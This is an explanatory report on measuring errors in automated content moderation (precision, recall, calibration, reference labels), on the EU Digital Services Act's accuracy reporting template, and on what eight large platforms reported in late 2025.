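# What accuracy disclosures regulators demand from automated content moderation

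## How errors in automated moderation are measured

Automated moderation is the use of software to detect, remove or restrict content on an online service, with or without a human decision. Social networks, video sites and some messaging services depend on it because users post far more than any staff could review. Companies usually detect copies of known material with hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of new files with those of files that people have already judged. They assess new material with classifiers, models that score how likely each item is to break a rule. Similar classifiers, called safety filters, screen what people type into AI chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

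Automated moderation software makes two kinds of mistakes: it flags or removes items that the rules permit (false positives), and it leaves up items that break them (false negatives, or misses). Several laws now oblige companies to disclose how often this happens. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. The Act gives no formula, so a company could report whichever measure suits it best, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The measures can differ widely, since a filter can classify 99% of all posts correctly even when eleven of every twelve posts it removes are permitted.

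### From a score to an action

In the usual set-up, as described in the curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a hate speech classifier gives a post a score between 0 and 1. The company chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and what the action will be. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A company can also set several thresholds for the same score. In TSPA's example, the system removes everything above 0.99 and queues everything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

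The classifier's scores for violating and permitted posts overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. If the company raises the threshold, the system flags fewer permitted posts but misses more violating ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A company can therefore cut its false positives sharply without improving its technology, as long as it accepts more misses.

In early 2025, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the changes halved mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (its share of everything people saw there) rose from 0.06–0.07%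 to about 0.09%, and that of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Higher thresholds would be expected to have these effects, but other factors may have contributed. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of sharing in March, and the rise in violent content only partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

The trade-off between missing violations and flagging permitted posts is worse when scores separate the two groups poorly, as they do for hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on a representative sample of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. In all eight languages studied, any threshold that caught most of the hate also flagged a great deal of permitted speech. The main problem was tweets that were offensive, profane or aggressive but did not attack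 a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. The scores are therefore little use for automatic removal, but they can help human reviewers decide what to read first, since about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2%.

Some newer systems leave almost no room to adjust the decision threshold. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, which Tonneau and colleagues also tested, classified each tweet without giving a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safety filter that writes out its reasoning before deciding, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1% of permitted items, the filter caught only about a tenth of the violations it had caught without that limit.

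### Four outcomes, four formulas

Every decision, checked against a judgment of what the item really is, lands in one of four boxes.

| | Item breaks the rule | Item is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **System leaves it up** | False negative, or miss (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The basic measures are different fractions of these counts:

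- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all decisions, to act or not to act, that are correct.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged or removed items that really break the rule.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violating items that the system catches.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted items that the system wrongly flags.

Prevalence is the share of all items that break the rule, calculated as (TP + FN) divided by the total. It describes the content rather than the filter, but it strongly affects the other figures.

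If 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, prevalence is 0.1%. Rates around this level are normal. Tonneau and colleagues judged 0.29% of tweets hateful, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. On those 1,000,000 posts, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 900 posts and wrongly flag 9,990.

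| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Left up** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are violations. It catches 900 of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted posts, which is 9,990. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. Its accuracy, the share of all posts it classifies correctly, is (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. A filter that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%, because it would classify all 999,000 permitted posts correctly.

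A filter that flags nothing can be more accurate than one that catches violations. A working filter gains one correct decision for each violation it catches and loses one for each permitted post it flags, so it is more accurate than flagging nothing only if its precision is above 50%. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations, and the company raises the filter's threshold until recall falls from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate falls to 0.1%. The filter now catches 600 violations, leaving 300 more online than before, and wrongly flags 999 permitted posts. Precision rises to 37.5% and accuracy to 99.86%, which is still below the 99.9% accuracy of flagging nothing.

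Wei and colleagues showed on real comments that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it over about 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human annotators had labelled 5.9% of the comments toxic, so removing nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

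Precision depends on how many of the tested posts break the rule, so a figure measured on one set of posts may not hold for another. If half the posts in a test set broke the rule, the filter from the worked example would have a precision of 98.9% instead of 8.3%, with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate. Test sets like this are common, for good reasons. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes an adult-content test set that the image-sharing platform deliberately balances between violating and permitted items, because a random sample would contain too few violations to be informative. A balanced set is fine for comparing two filters, but a precision figure from it would badly misrepresent a filter's precision on the live platform.

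Readers often confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent posts that are flagged, with precision, which is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 1%, but 91.7% of flagged posts were innocent. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was an error, but less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content was removed in error. The second figure is small mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

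### Why misses are harder to count

To estimate precision, a company needs only the items it has already acted on. It has people recheck a random sample of them and counts how many broke the rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025), a page explaining the metric, describes this procedure and its 95% confidence range. In the worked example, a sample of 500 flagged posts, about 41 of them real violations, would be enough to estimate precision to within two or three percentage points.

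Estimating recall requires knowing how many violations the system missed, and these are unmarked among all the posts it left up. In the worked example, they are 100 posts out of 989,110, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those posts at random could expect to find about one violation, so estimating recall takes a lot of human review. User complaints are a poor substitute. Pinterest staff found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations and confirmed user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that users under-report many harms and that some seek out the prohibited content and don't want to report it.

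Several platforms measure prevalence. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples the content people see and labels how much of it should not be there. Pinterest does this daily, using its classifiers' scores to oversample risky items and then reweighting the results to correct for this. Prevalence is useful, but it doesn't measure recall, because a low figure may mean either that the filter catches nearly everything or that few people posted anything bad. It also usually counts views rather than posts, so one violating video with a million viewers weighs more than thousands that nobody opened.

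Outsiders can also estimate how much moderation misses if they get the data. Tonneau and colleagues used a copy of the public tweets captured about ten minutes after posting, had people label a sample, and checked five months later which were gone. Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% had disappeared. This is an upper limit on the share that Twitter's software and staff together removed, because some users will have deleted their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, accounted for 8.6%. The method depended on public access to Twitter's data, which has since been reduced.

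### Whose judgment counts as correct

Sorting moderation decisions into true and false positives and negatives requires knowing which posts break the rule. In practice, a decision counts as right or wrong only by comparison with a reference judgment, usually a human reviewer's. This may seem a minor issue for spam or nudity, but it is a serious problem for hate speech, threats and harassment, because trained people reading the same post under the same rules often disagree.

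The study by Tonneau and colleagues is the largest recent measurement. Three trained native speakers independently sorted each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance. For two reviewers, the simplest form is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two reviewers agree on 90% of posts and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 across the whole sample and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The annotators saw the tweets without images, so a platform's own moderators might do somewhat better.

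Raw percentage agreement can hide disagreement between annotators, just as accuracy can hide a bad filter. When one project asked annotators to mark scams, they agreed on more than 97% of tweets, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.25 across languages. Nearly all the agreement was about tweets that were obviously not scams.

Written rules improve agreement between annotators, but only up to a point. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts on Facebook, reports a kappa of 0.52 when annotators applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they relied on personal opinion. Legal definitions seem even harder to apply consistently. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reports an average agreement of 0.19 among three experts who judged whether posts were prosecutable under Greek law. The panel was small, but the result matters for any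 statute that requires platforms to report on illegal content rather than content that breaks their own terms.

Working moderators also contradict one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, where moderators had taken opposing actions on the same item. Nearly half of those entries came from cases involving a bot, and disputes among humans alone account for about 7% of the log. The moderators were volunteers in mostly political communities, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. It may also understate disagreement, since a dispute enters the log only if a second moderator intervenes. Disagreement also varies by type of content. Two annotators who labelled posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation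 Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) agreed on every post in the safe group and disagreed mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Errors in the reference judgment carry over into the published figure. If a filter never removes a permitted post, but a reviewer wrongly judges one in twenty of its removals to be permitted, measured precision is 95% even though true precision is 100%. The distortion can be much worse when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a labeller who catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted items as violations. If true prevalence is 0.10%, measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double.

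A figure can also change because reviewers label content differently, even if the content itself stays the same. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

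Companies try to improve the reference labels they use to measure errors. Meta may have two people label a sample, with a third to break ties. Pinterest has policy specialists build a "golden set" of carefully judged items, then tests other reviewers and automated systems against it. Tian and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether reviewers agree with one another) from correctness (whether they agree with the specialists). A team can score high on reliability and low on correctness if everyone misunderstands the policy in the same way. Because the specialists work for Pinterest, even a perfect score shows only that the company applies its rules as it interprets them.

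### Calibration

The measures described so far treat each decision as right or wrong. Calibration measures how closely a classifier's scores match the actual rate of violations. If a classifier gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.8, about 800 of them should be violations. If only 500 are, the classifier is overconfident, and a company that removes all 1,000, expecting a fifth of the removals to be mistaken, will be wrong about half of them. A classifier can rank posts well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score from a well-calibrated classifier were halved, the posts would stay in the same order, and precision and recall would not change as long as the threshold was halved too. But about 80% of the posts scored 0.4 would then be violations, twice the rate the score implies.

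Tests of safety filters show that accurate classifiers can be poorly calibrated, and well-calibrated ones can miss many violations. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the strongest classifiers gave less reliable confidence estimates than the paper's own model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the model with the best overall calibration of those it ranked also had the highest miss rate. Good calibration is therefore no substitute for recall. Calibration matters most where a company uses scores to decide which posts a human should see, as in TSPA's band between 0.8 and 0.99. That arrangement assumes that the classifier is unsure about the same posts that people find difficult. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident about posts on which people disagree more, in which case satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language may never reach a reviewer.

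### Reading a published figure

A reader needs to know which population each published figure covers, whose judgment it relies on and which threshold was in force before comparing it with another. Meta's latest precision figures, for the first half of 2026, are around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. They cover removed content, including most but not all enforcement actions, and pool many policies, so a weak hate speech classifier could go unnoticed in the average. The choice of population would be wider still for recall. Wei and colleagues point out that a platform could count misses among all visible content or only among posts that users have flagged, and could count illegal content or breaches of its own terms.

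Meta's figures rely on the judgments of its own labellers. Its explanation of the metric gives no threshold, and a single threshold is unlikely to exist because the figure pools so many systems. This makes changes in precision hard to interpret. Instagram's precision rose from a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026. Better classifiers could explain the rise, but so could higher thresholds, which would leave more violations up. Without a recall figure for the same period, nobody outside the company can distinguish between these explanations.

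## What the EU Digital Services Act requires platforms to report

Two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) require companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Article 15(1)(e) requires nearly all online intermediaries to describe their automated tools, including the tools' purposes and safeguards, and to give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language. Both requirements apply to removing posts and to reducing their visibility, whether the content is illegal or breaks the company's own terms.

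The Act defines neither "accuracy" nor "rate of error". Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required companies to use a common template with separate figures for accuracy, precision and recall. Each company still decides which posts to test, how many to check and who judges them, so the same figure can mean quite different things on two platforms.

### Who reports, and how often

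Since 17 February 2024, providers of "intermediary services", a category that runs from internet access companies to social networks, have had to publish a moderation report at least once a year. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Very large platforms and search engines report every six months. The European Commission's overview page, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, links to reports from more than twenty of these very large services, including TikTok, Wikipedia, the online clothing retailer Zalando and, since August 2026, WhatsApp Channels. They all use the same form.

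The European Commission also aligned the reporting periods, which used to depend on when it designated each service as very large. Reports are due two months after each period ends.

| | Very large platforms and search engines | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| **Period covered** | January–June and July–December | Calendar year |
| **Deadline** | End of August and end of February | End of February |
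| **First data in the new template** | July–December 2025 | July–December 2025, within a longer transitional report |
| **First full year in the new template** | 2026 | 2026, due by the end of February 2027 |

Companies must keep each report public for at least five years. They may publish a corrected version, but they must mark what changed, explain why and leave the old version online. This lets outsiders see whether a platform has revised an unfavorable figure.

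### Reports before the common template

The first reports from very large platforms appeared in October and November 2023, and for about two years each company chose its own format. An early LinkedIn report covered only 25 August to 30 September, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). Of the social media platforms compared in that paper, only Pinterest separated manual, hybrid and automated moderation.

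Companies also used different measures of error. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) lists "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" among the labels earlier researchers had found in platforms' reports. These measures are not interchangeable, since an overturn rate, for instance, depends on how many people contest a decision. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy information that platforms had published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless". Davy traces the weakness of the Act's metrics to its drafting. The final list closely resembles one in the Commission's 2020 consultation questionnaire, which had asked companies what they already published voluntarily.

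The Commission opened a consultation on a draft template on 8 December 2023, as Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission consults on format of future transparency reports* (2023) recorded. The draft would have done little to improve reporting on errors. Wei and colleagues point out that its numerical part asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", without further guidance. If both rates describe the same decisions, the error rate is one minus the accuracy rate.

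The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) objected that the draft implementing act went beyond the Digital Services Act's reporting duties and required too much detail. *Feedback on the Digital Services Act’s Draft Implementing Act* (2024), from the industry group CCIA Europe, called for changes to avoid misleading comparisons between services with different business models. The civil liberties group Liberties, by contrast, wanted each provider to explain how it calculates accuracy and error rates.

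The final regulation, adopted on 4 November 2024, names precision and recall and requires an explanation of the method. On this subject, the critics who wanted more disclosure got more of what they wanted than industry did. But CCIA Europe's worry about misleading comparisons was fair, and the final text does not remove it, because figures under a common heading look comparable even if each company has calculated them differently.

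### The numerical fields

Each provider completes one set of numerical fields and one set of written answers for every service it offers. In the numerical part of the European Commission's template, a platform enters accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1. It does this for all its automated moderation, and then separately for three parts of it:

- action on the platform's own initiative
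- the handling of notices, in which people report content they consider illegal
- the handling of notices from trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports get priority

Very large platforms must also report the three measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Each therefore reports at least 84 values: 12 for the four groups above and 72 for the languages. Search engines do not have to complete the language rows, and no platform has to report on other languages, such as Arabic or Russian, however many of its EU users write in them.

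The number of values should be much larger in practice, because a company must use separate rows for each type of moderation system, "e.g. per classifier". It may also add rows for images, audio, video and text. The requirement for separate system rows is potentially the most useful rule in the template, because it would expose a weak classifier that a pooled figure hides. However, the template has no column for the system's name, so the company can identify it only in a free-text column headed "Contextual information", where it must also give details of each indicator and justify its choice. This will make it hard to match classifiers across platforms automatically.

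The template is poorly suited to systems that combine software with human review. Companies count measures taken "solely" by automated means separately from measures taken without them. If a classifier flags a post and a person decides to remove it, the removal does not clearly belong in either count. It is also unclear whether the accuracy rows should cover a classifier that only chooses what reviewers see, because the instructions refer in one place to classifiers "used to identify" content and in another to "automatically removed content".

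Posts often mix languages, and the instructions contain a rule for assigning them. If an official order or a user's notice specifies a language, the platform uses that one. Otherwise it uses the main language of the part that breaks the rule. Take a German video with English subtitles:

- If the speech is the problem, the video counts as German.
- If the subtitles are the problem, it counts as English.
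- If both are equally to blame, it counts under both languages.
- If only the pictures break the rule, it does not enter the language figures at all.

The language figures therefore don't add up to the total, and they may barely reflect a classifier that looks for nudity in photographs. The rule also assigns a language only to content the platform has acted on, but recall for Hungarian, for example, depends on the Hungarian posts the platform missed. The company has to find its own way to sort missed posts by language.

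CTU's *Transparency Reports*, a guidance page from the Czech regulator, recommends that companies enter a number if something happened, enter 0 if it could have happened but did not, and leave the cell empty if they never do it. This works for a count of removals, but it gives no suitable entry for recall if a platform runs a filter and has never measured how much it misses. A 0 would mean that the filter caught nothing, and an empty cell would suggest that the row does not apply. The platform would have to give a reason for the omission, since the Commission treats a report as incomplete if it omits parts of the template without "a specific and objective reason".

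### The written explanations

Each written answer can be up to 5,000 characters long. In the field on accuracy and error, the European Commission requires companies to describe "the input criteria that produce these indicators" and the methodology behind them. This description may be more useful than the figures, because readers should be able to learn from it whether a precision of 0.96 came from a random sample of removals or from a less demanding test. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

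The instructions then suggest further metrics, which form four pairs. The two rates in each pair add up to 100%. The last column gives their values for the worked example from the previous section, in which a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one post in 1,000 breaks the rule.

| Optional metric | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, hit rate, true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
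| Miss rate (false negative rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.3% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 91.7% |
| Specificity (selectivity, true negative rate) | TN / (TN + FP) | 99% |
| False positive rate (fall-out) | FP / (TN + FP) | 1% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.99% |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) | 0.01% |

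The first four rows only repeat or invert the compulsory figures. In principle, a reader could work out the other four as well, provided that the company measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same set of items and did not round them too heavily. Every wrong decision is either a miss or a false positive. As a share of all items, misses are prevalence × (1 − recall), and false positives are prevalence × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together they equal 1 − accuracy, so:

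Prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

In the worked example, this comes to 0.01009 / 10.09, or 0.1%, as expected. Outsiders can use the formula to check a published report. A result near 50% would mean that the company had used a test set in which half the items broke the rule, far more than on a live platform. A result above 100% is impossible, so it would mean that the three figures did not all describe the same items. Neither the compulsory nor the optional metrics include calibration.

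Companies should also describe, "where possible", how accuracy and error vary between groups, "such as demographic categories or types of products". This comparison matters because a filter could have good average accuracy and still wrongly flag one group's posts far more often than another's. But a platform that does not record its users' ethnicity or religion can easily argue that the comparison was not possible.

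In another written field, a company must give some measure of how much violating content users encountered, for example its share of all views, and where applicable an estimate of how many views such content received before the platform acted. This resembles the prevalence figures that Facebook publishes. In principle, prevalence helps to check a claim about recall. Wei and colleagues show that dividing the violations a platform acted on by the total number of violations gives the recall of its moderation as a whole. But a share of views can't be used directly in that calculation, which counts posts.

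### What a company can still choose

It is also unclear which content the figures should cover. The instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if read literally. A set of removed posts contains no violating posts that the filter missed, so recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. The filter in the worked example would have a reported accuracy of 8.3% instead of 99.0%, and a recall of 100% instead of 90%. To calculate meaningful recall, a company must also sample content it left up, but the template does not specify whether that means all visible content or only posts that users have reported.

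The Act also leaves open whether a company should test its decisions against the law or against its own terms. Testing against the law is harder, because the Act counts content as illegal if it breaches EU law or the law of any member state. Wei and colleagues warn that measuring recall for illegal content is feasible only if someone first turns the legal definitions into guidelines that reviewers without legal training can apply. Platforms have already done this for their own terms, so most will presumably use those. A platform with very permissive rules could then score well while leaving a lot of illegal speech online.

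The template also doesn't set a minimum sample size or require a margin of error, and small samples can produce recall estimates far from the true figure. Suppose the company in the worked example, whose true recall is 90%, checks 1,000 of the posts it left up. There is a 90% chance that it will find no violations and estimate recall at 100%. If it finds one, the estimate drops to 48%. A careful company would disclose this uncertainty in its description of the method, but companies can report 1.00 without doing so.

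Reliable estimates require many labels when violations are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that a company would have to label 95,941 random posts to estimate a rate of one missed violation per 1,000 posts to within 20%, with 95% confidence. Repeating this for 24 languages would take 2.3 million labels every six months. They propose stratified sampling, in which a classifier first sorts posts into groups by score and reviewers then label more posts from the groups where the outcome is least certain. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final judgments. In simulations, the best version reduced the work by up to half.

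They also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. Recall was at most about 10% in the politics community and 84% in the legal advice community. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. Estimates like these would need roughly 1,000 to 5,000 labels per community, which is affordable, but personal attacks were relatively common, at 1.5% to 7% of the comments still visible. Even an efficient method will need many more labels for rarer violations in smaller languages. The Commission could reasonably have accepted wider margins of error there, but it would still have helped to make companies state them.

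Companies must describe the "parameters" of their automated tools, but only qualitatively, so a statement such as "We use a high confidence threshold" may be enough. The rules also set no minimum level of performance. A recital of the Act calls for technology "sufficiently reliable" to keep errors as low as possible but gives no number, and companies need not declare a target of their own in advance.

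### Three readings of "accuracy"

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, identify three ways a company could produce its accuracy indicator under the current text. It could use the outcome of complaints, have people re-review a sample of decisions, or describe its performance only in words.

Platforms can measure accuracy from complaints with little extra work, because they already record them. They calculate accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully contested. But most people don't complain. Suppose the filter in the worked example removes all 10,890 posts it flags, 9,990 of them wrongly, and that 5% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain and win. The platform then reverses about 500 removals and can report that 95.4% of its decisions stood, although only 8.3% were right. It could raise the figure further by rejecting more complaints or making them harder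 to file. Agarwal and colleagues add that outsiders can't use the complaint record to test such a figure, because the figure is calculated from that same record.

Re-reviewing a sample takes more work, and the company must repeat it every period. The work is modest for precision, since a sample of 500 removals in each of the 24 languages comes to 12,000. The method is weakest in small languages and narrow policy areas, where there may not be 500 removals to check. Measuring recall requires the much larger samples of left-up posts described above. The results are also limited because reviewers usually apply the same rulebook as the system and may share its mistakes. Still, this is the only one of the three readings that produces real evidence about error rates. The result does not depend on who complains, and outsiders can compare it with complaint outcomes.

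The third option, a description without figures, takes almost no effort and gives outsiders nothing to test. It is harder to defend now than it was under Article 15 alone, because a company that leaves the template's numerical rows empty has to justify the omission, and "we have not measured it" is not obviously an objective reason. The complaint-based reading is easier to defend under the template, because it produces a number to report and the template does not forbid it, but the company now has to disclose that it used this reading.

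### Guidance and enforcement so far

Official guidance has mostly concerned the format and timing of reports. When the template took effect, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) listed the accuracy of automated systems among what providers must report, without explaining how to measure it. The first harmonised reports came out in February 2026. The Commission's notice about them, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), highlights how easily readers can now compare the volume of moderation across platforms. It also notes that the reports can be checked against the DSA Transparency Database, a public record of individual moderation decisions, but does not mention precision or recall.

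Guidance on accuracy would have been useful, because the first round of reporting went badly even on basic matters. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that only four of the eight large platforms they studied had reported these measures by language. They also note that several of the Commission's formal proceedings against major platforms involve alleged transparency failures. But as of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have taken public action over the accuracy, precision and recall fields, revised the template, or explained how companies should calculate the figures.

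The Commission seems able to fix more by itself than Davy suggests, though this is debatable. Davy argues that the Act gives it no direct way to develop the basic reporting requirements, and that the implementing regulation prescribed a format without addressing the definitions of metrics. But the Commission has already used its power over templates to require precision and recall, which the Act never mentions, and the regulation describes that power as covering the "form, content and other details" of reports. Requiring a sample size and a margin of error beside each figure would be a much smaller step. A binding definition of accuracy might require amending the Act, whose next scheduled review is due by 2027.

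## What eight large social media platforms reported

The first reports in the EU's common template cover July to December 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the data files of the eight social media platforms that the European Commission originally designated as very large: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Six of the eight reported both accuracy and precision above 0.9. Recall, the share of violating content that the automated systems catch, varied widely. X reported 98.65%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for user content.

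The companies must have measured different things, because differences in technology can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Arithmetic on the published figures gives a fair idea of what several of them measured.

### The reported figures

These are the overall values for each platform's automated moderation. YouTube filed separate figures for advertisements.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
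|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

Trujillo and colleagues print every value to four decimal places, but the trailing zeros suggest that most companies rounded to two or three. YouTube entered narrow ranges instead of the single numbers specified in the template, so its values in the table are simplified. The researchers list this as a formatting fault, but if the ranges express sampling error, they give readers useful information beyond what the template requires.

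The platforms rank differently on accuracy than on recall. Facebook ties for first on accuracy but is second to last on recall, while Snapchat is last on accuracy but second on recall.

### Working backwards to the test set

The formula from the previous section can be used to check whether a company's figures are consistent. It gives the share of violating items in a test set if the company calculated accuracy, precision and recall on that set.

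The results below are calculations from the published figures. No company reported them. The last column allows for rounding.

| Platform | Implied share of violating items | Range allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Close to 0% | Up to about 1% |
| Instagram | Close to 0% | Up to about 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 7% | 3–11% |
| YouTube (ads) | 59% | 58–59% |
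| Pinterest | 74% | 63–86% |
| X | 75% | 74–76% |
| TikTok | 96% | 95–98% |
| Snapchat | 145% (impossible) | Impossible |

Violations usually make up well under 1% of content on a live social network, so the results for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content are roughly what a sample of ordinary posts would produce. The results for Pinterest, X and TikTok suggest that these companies tested their systems on collections made up mostly of violations.

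The shares can be taken literally only if each company measured precision and recall on a single test set. If a company measured precision on a sample of removals and recall on other data, or averaged the figures of many classifiers, the result could be almost anything. In either case, Facebook's recall of 0.52 and TikTok's 0.938 can't be meaningfully ranked against each other.

### Meta's perfect accuracy

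Facebook's reported accuracy of 1.00 is what one would expect if violations are rare, even with a recall of 0.52. Suppose 4,000 of 1,000,000 posts on Facebook break the rules. At the reported recall, the automated systems catch 2,080 of them and miss 1,920. At the reported precision, they also wrongly flag about 87 permitted posts. With 2,007 wrong decisions in a million, accuracy is 99.8%, which rounds to 1.00. A system that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.6%, which also rounds to 1.00.

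Meta's statement that it removes less than 1% of what people post fits this explanation. Facebook's accuracy figure therefore shows little more than that violations are rare there. Facebook's recall is much more informative. It shows that the software misses nearly half of the violating content, though some of that may still be removed after a user reports it or a reviewer finds it.

Low recall is also to be expected after Meta raised its thresholds in early 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study of the same eight platforms' reports by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The first round of harmonised reports has no earlier recall figures to compare with 0.52 and 0.73, so it can't show how much recall fell as a result.

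Facebook and Instagram share their moderation guidelines, infrastructure and staff, so the difference in recall between them probably comes from what people post or from how Meta drew the samples. In its last Facebook report before the template, Meta (2025) warned that it could not always provide data for Facebook alone. The two different recall figures suggest that it can at least measure recall separately for each platform.

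Meta's voluntary measure of global precision for Instagram was a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, but its EU report for the second half of that year gives 97%. About 13% of removals were therefore mistakes by the first measure and 3% by the second. The figures could both be right, because the EU figure covers only automated moderation, while the global one covers most kinds of enforcement, and automated systems may handle a larger share of the easy cases, such as obvious spam. But a reader who saw only the EU report would think Instagram made far fewer mistakes than the global figure suggests.

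### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

YouTube's figures for user content imply that about 1.1% of the tested items broke the rules. Out of 1,000,000 such items, the automated systems would catch 16 of the 10,814 violations and wrongly flag two or three permitted items. Their accuracy would be 98.92%, which to two decimal places is the same as that of a system that flagged nothing.

This is unlikely to describe YouTube's moderation as a whole. For those six months, the company reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its own terms. If automated systems alone took half of them, a precision of 0.8635 would mean that about 13 million were correct. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, the total would be about 8.6 billion, or 18 for each of the 479 million monthly users that YouTube reported in the EU. Spam comments could account for a great many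 violations, but probably not that many.

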